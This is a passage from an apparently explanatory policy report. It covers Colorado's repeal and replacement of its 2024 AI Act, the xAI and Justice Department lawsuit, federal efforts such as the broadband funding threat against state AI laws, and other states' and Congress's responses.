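The repeal came five months after the order, and both Polis and Rodriguez linked the rewriting of the law to Washington. Polis mentioned the broadband money in December. One reason Rodriguez gave the committee on 5 May for the weaker bill was that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI".

I would not lean heavily on either remark.

 

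Polis had wanted the law changed since he signed it, long before anyone threatened the state's federal funding. Rodriguez spoke of the administration's direction in general, and by then the Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit against the Act. Rodriguez mostly blamed lobbying by technology companies, saying that with the money they had spent, "We could have probably built a wing here at the Capitol."

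Most of the repeal was also under way before the order. In June 2024, Polis, Rodriguez and Weiser committed to loosening the Act, and Rodriguez's failed April 2025 bill would have removed its central duty of reasonable care. The August delay and the working group also came before the draft order leaked.

The order could still have influenced the terms. The working group did much of its bargaining after December, and if it had failed, the 2024 Act would have taken effect on 30 June. That prospect gave unions and consumer groups a reason to hold out for a stronger bill. But the order threatened Colorado with lawsuits and lost funds, which made keeping the old law riskier and gave those groups more reason to settle. This would help to explain why the impact assessments were dropped in 2026, whereas the April 2025 bill had only postponed the Act's most demanding requirements.

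But other things also changed that winter. The new group negotiated in private, whereas the first had debated in public. In February the software company Palantir announced that it was moving its headquarters from Denver to Miami, and business leaders blamed the 2024 Act. Consumer advocates and unions had also been ready to compromise in August 2025, before the order. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a member of the group, told the committee that "tradeoffs and concessions were made on all sides", which fits either explanation.

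The lawsuit was a separate pressure, and it came too late to shape the deal. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, more than three weeks after the working group published its proposal, and the bill barely departed from that proposal. The suit may have made legislators more eager to pass the bill. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) reports that sponsors said repealing the Act would make the case moot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to industry opposition and the lawsuit and does not mention the order. The proposal also affected the lawsuit. Arnold & Porter explains that enforcement of the Act stopped in April because the group's bill was likely to replace it, so legislators had less reason to fear the June deadline.

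Connecticut's legislature passed an AI law against bias in employment the same spring, so the order did not stop every state from acting. The comparison is imperfect because Colorado was the only state the order named.

Colorado would probably have weakened the 2024 Act in 2026 even without the order, because many of its officials wanted to. It is much less clear whether the impact assessments would have survived in some form. Answering that would require an account of the working group's private meetings between December and March, especially from the union and consumer members who agreed to give up the assessments.

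## How far was the order carried out, against Colorado and other states?

The order set up a federal task force to sue states over their AI laws, but the first lawsuit against the 2024 Act came from xAI, the company that makes the Grok model. On 9 April 2026 it sued Attorney General Weiser in the federal court for Colorado, asking the court to declare the Act unconstitutional and to bar Weiser from enforcing it against the company.

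*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarises xAI's arguments. The company said that the Act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and favouring some viewpoints, that it regulated businesses outside Colorado, and that its key terms were too vague to follow. xAI also said that the Act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because it banned discrimination but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI's complaint accused Colorado of making developers abandon objective truth-seeking for the state's views on topics such as racial justice, which is close to the order's own charge.

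xAI had already tried to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended that law while the case went on, and xAI appealed.

### The Justice Department's argument

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the Colorado case on xAI's side. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. The request was the administration's first move in court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

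The department intervened under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the United States join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. So the department did not need to argue preemption or interstate commerce, the grounds that the order had suggested. Its announcement did not mention the task force. Cooper and colleagues still thought the intervention could well have resulted from the order. That seems right, since the Justice Department (2026) repeated the order's complaint about laws that "force AI models to produce false results".

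The department argued that the Act compelled discrimination. Deployers had to monitor their systems for gaps between groups, some of which are inevitable. A deployer afraid of liability would adjust its system until the gaps closed, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In the hiring example, the employer with sound ratings would increase the number of group B applicants it recommends from 24 to 40 because of their race. On the department's view, a state that pushes companies to do this is itself discriminating.

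The department also challenged the law's exemption for efforts to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department objected that the exemption authorised companies to treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires.

Colorado has not had to answer, because the case stopped almost at once. Its best reply to the first argument is that checking results by group does not mean treating anyone differently because of their group. The employer with biased ratings can correct them without giving any applicant a bonus for race. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under federal housing law and told judges to prefer race-neutral remedies. Colorado's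 Act covered only unlawful disparities, and it treated unlawful racial adjustments as violations too. Title VII puts similar pressure on employers, so if that pressure alone made a law unconstitutional, Title VII would be vulnerable too.

The administration might welcome that result. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. It is also unsettled whether such liability is constitutional. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters whose city had thrown out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

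The department has a stronger argument against the diversity exemption. Colorado could say that the exemption only withheld one state penalty, that federal discrimination law still applied, and that advertising in more neighbourhoods excludes nobody, though the text was not limited to advertising. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a California provision that protected property owners who refused to sell or rent to people because of race. The Court found that the provision encouraged private discrimination. A judge who found the same fault in Colorado's exemption might, however, strike out only the exemption and leave the rest of the Act in place.

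### The agreed pause

On the day the department joined, the parties asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might soon replace the Act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. Under his order, Weiser may not investigate or penalise a violation of the 2024 Act, or of any law that replaced it in that session, if the violation happens before the date 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the state adopting its final rules.

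The pause appears to protect every company, because the text on the docket does not limit it to xAI. Some accounts, however, describe it as protecting xAI alone.

If Weiser adopted final rules on 20 December 2026, xAI would have until 17 January 2027 to file. If the court then ruled on 31 March, the protected period would run to 14 April. An employer that had ignored the 2026 Act since its duties began on 1 January would have broken the law for three and a half months, and the attorney general could never penalise it for that. People could still bring discrimination claims under older laws.

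Weiser gave up little by agreeing to the pause in April, because the 2024 Act was probably about to be replaced. The pause is a bigger concession now that it also covers the replacement. His office declined to comment when the Justice Department intervened, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Agreeing to the pause was much less confrontational than taking the administration to court, as he had promised to do in December.

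Chung reasoned that a pause would save everyone the cost of litigating and would not hurt anyone outside the case. He did not consider whether the Act was constitutional, nor has any other judge. The rules were still in draft on 26 October, when Crenshaw commented on them, so xAI's 28 days had not begun. In mid-November the docket showed nothing after April except a lawyer's withdrawal, and the case does not appear to have progressed since.

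When the case resumes, both complaints will need rewriting. The 2026 Act has no separate duty to prevent discrimination, and that duty was the department's main target. Chung's order allows xAI to amend its complaint.

### A second case, in Minnesota

The department supported xAI again in August, this time against a Minnesota law that bans "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban restricts speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports the department's filing. *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story, 2026) explains that it was a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view of a case without joining it.

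On 4 September, the judge refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reason was that xAI sued almost three months after Minnesota enacted the ban. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment, but he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day.

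It was strange for the administration to oppose this ban on fake nude images. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and the ban seems to be such a law.

Judges in California and Minnesota have refused xAI's requests to block state AI laws. Colorado is the exception, but the state agreed to the pause. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against a state AI law.

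### The missed deadlines

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January, a day early, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in April that three steps due from other agencies on 11 March had still not appeared. The table shows what is known about each of the order's main tools.

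| Tool | Due | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 29 April; later status unclear |
| Condition on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Undecided on 30 June; no AI condition reported in September's guidance |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; apparently not final |
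| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Cannot fall due until the list is out |
| Draft bill for Congress | None | Four pages of priorities, released in March |

The communications commission's proceeding and the broadband condition were both delayed because they depend on a list that the Commerce Department had not published. Some websites reported that the department published it on 11 March, but Axios and Cooper et al. both found in late April that it had not.

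The White House also tried persuasion. According to Axios, officials had been calling state legislators, and the White House had intervened in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. Officials can make such calls without an agency rule or a court ruling, and the calls leave little public record. They may have changed more bills than the formal tools did, though nobody seems to have counted them.

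### The broadband money

Bullock had expected the funding threat to be the order's most effective tool. The order threatened to withhold about $21 billion left over from BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The money was left over because the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, made states choose cheaper projects in 2025.

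The Commerce Department may lack the power to withhold the broadband money. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, points out that the broadband statute never mentions AI. The statute divides the money among states by a formula based mostly on how many places lack service. The agency can reject a state's spending plan that is not "in the public interest", but McGrail argues that this phrase refers to what the state wants to buy, not to its other laws.

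The administration argues that AI services increase demand for fast internet, so state laws that hold back AI undermine the networks. McGrail's best objection is that this theory has no obvious limit. Cryptocurrency also uses the internet, so the same theory would let the agency punish states for their cryptocurrency laws. Courts usually look for clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question that large or attaches such a condition to a state's grant. McGrail works for the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which is not neutral about state AI laws, but the objection rests on the statute's text.

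States might struggle to get a court to hear that argument. Under the statute, challenges go to a single federal court in Washington, which must uphold the agency's decision unless there was corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that this protection doesn't cover decisions outside the agency's powers, though McGrail notes that the Supreme Court has recently read that exception narrowly. The sum also looks too small to count as unconstitutional coercion. West Virginia is among the states with the most to lose, and its share is about $570 million, or 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget.

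The agency kept putting off the decision. In February Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that states would get to keep the money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. On 6 March the agency postponed its guidance, Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported. When a House subcommittee asked the agency's head, Arielle Roth, about the AI condition on 30 June, she replied that there was "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

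Guidance finally came on 3 September, but only for part of the money. States are to hold a new round of bidding to connect homes and businesses that the first round missed. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) does not mention any AI condition in the notice. It cites an outside estimate that the round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. NTIA will decide on other uses for the money once it knows more about the cost. If every step takes the full time allowed, the round will last until about June 2027.

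Colorado does not appear to have lost any broadband money because of its AI law. By June the agency had approved the main construction plans of every state except California and Illinois, so only Colorado's share of the leftover money was at risk. Polis's remark in December suggests that the threat may still have influenced the rewriting of the law, even though the agency never made it a rule. Repealing the Act may not have removed the risk, because the trade commission thinks the new law raises many of the same concerns.

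The agency has been much firmer about state rules on broadband itself. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reports that to accept a $1.42 billion construction grant, California had to stop enforcing its own rules on internet affordability and net neutrality for 14 years against the companies that receive the money. Those rules are obviously connected to a broadband programme, while AI hiring laws are not, but the case shows how a grant can make a state stop enforcing its laws without a court ruling.

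### What other states did

States kept passing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. It also found that states had moved from broad laws, including ones that held developers accountable for bias, to bills on narrower subjects, such as chatbots that talk to children or the risk that an advanced model could help cause a catastrophe.

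Illinois lawmakers voted almost unanimously to make developers of large models hire independent auditors. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent." Governor JB Pritzker later signed the bill, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

The retreat from broad state AI laws began before Trump signed the order in December 2025, so the order is a poor explanation for it. In March 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI that resembled Colorado's act. Like Polis, he worried about the burden on the technology industry. Texas considered a similar bill, then passed a much narrower one in June 2025. The Texas law bans AI systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it specifies that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent.

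Connecticut, by contrast, enacted a law on AI bias in employment in 2026. Some of its duties began on 1 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). One requires employers that give formal notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI played a part.

California has also gone ahead with its privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new Act. IAPP explains that they apply only to larger businesses or those that handle a lot of personal data, and only where software substantially replaces human judgement. Within those limits, they are stricter than Colorado's law. A business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it, although some hiring and admissions tools are exempt.

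### Congress

The White House's March proposal asked Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with its approach and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and expected Republicans to have trouble fitting it all into a bill that Democrats would support.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Prominent members of both parties attacked the draft within days. An AI safety group said it did too little about the dangers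 of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

On a plain reading, that draft would have left much of Colorado's law in place. The lender in the loan example uses a model but does not develop one, so its duties to notify customers and offer human review would probably have survived. The software company's duty to document its model would have been less likely to survive.

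Other members of Congress opposed the executive order, including Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to repeal it. By mid-September, dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set comprehensive rules for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*). As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law preempting state AI regulation.
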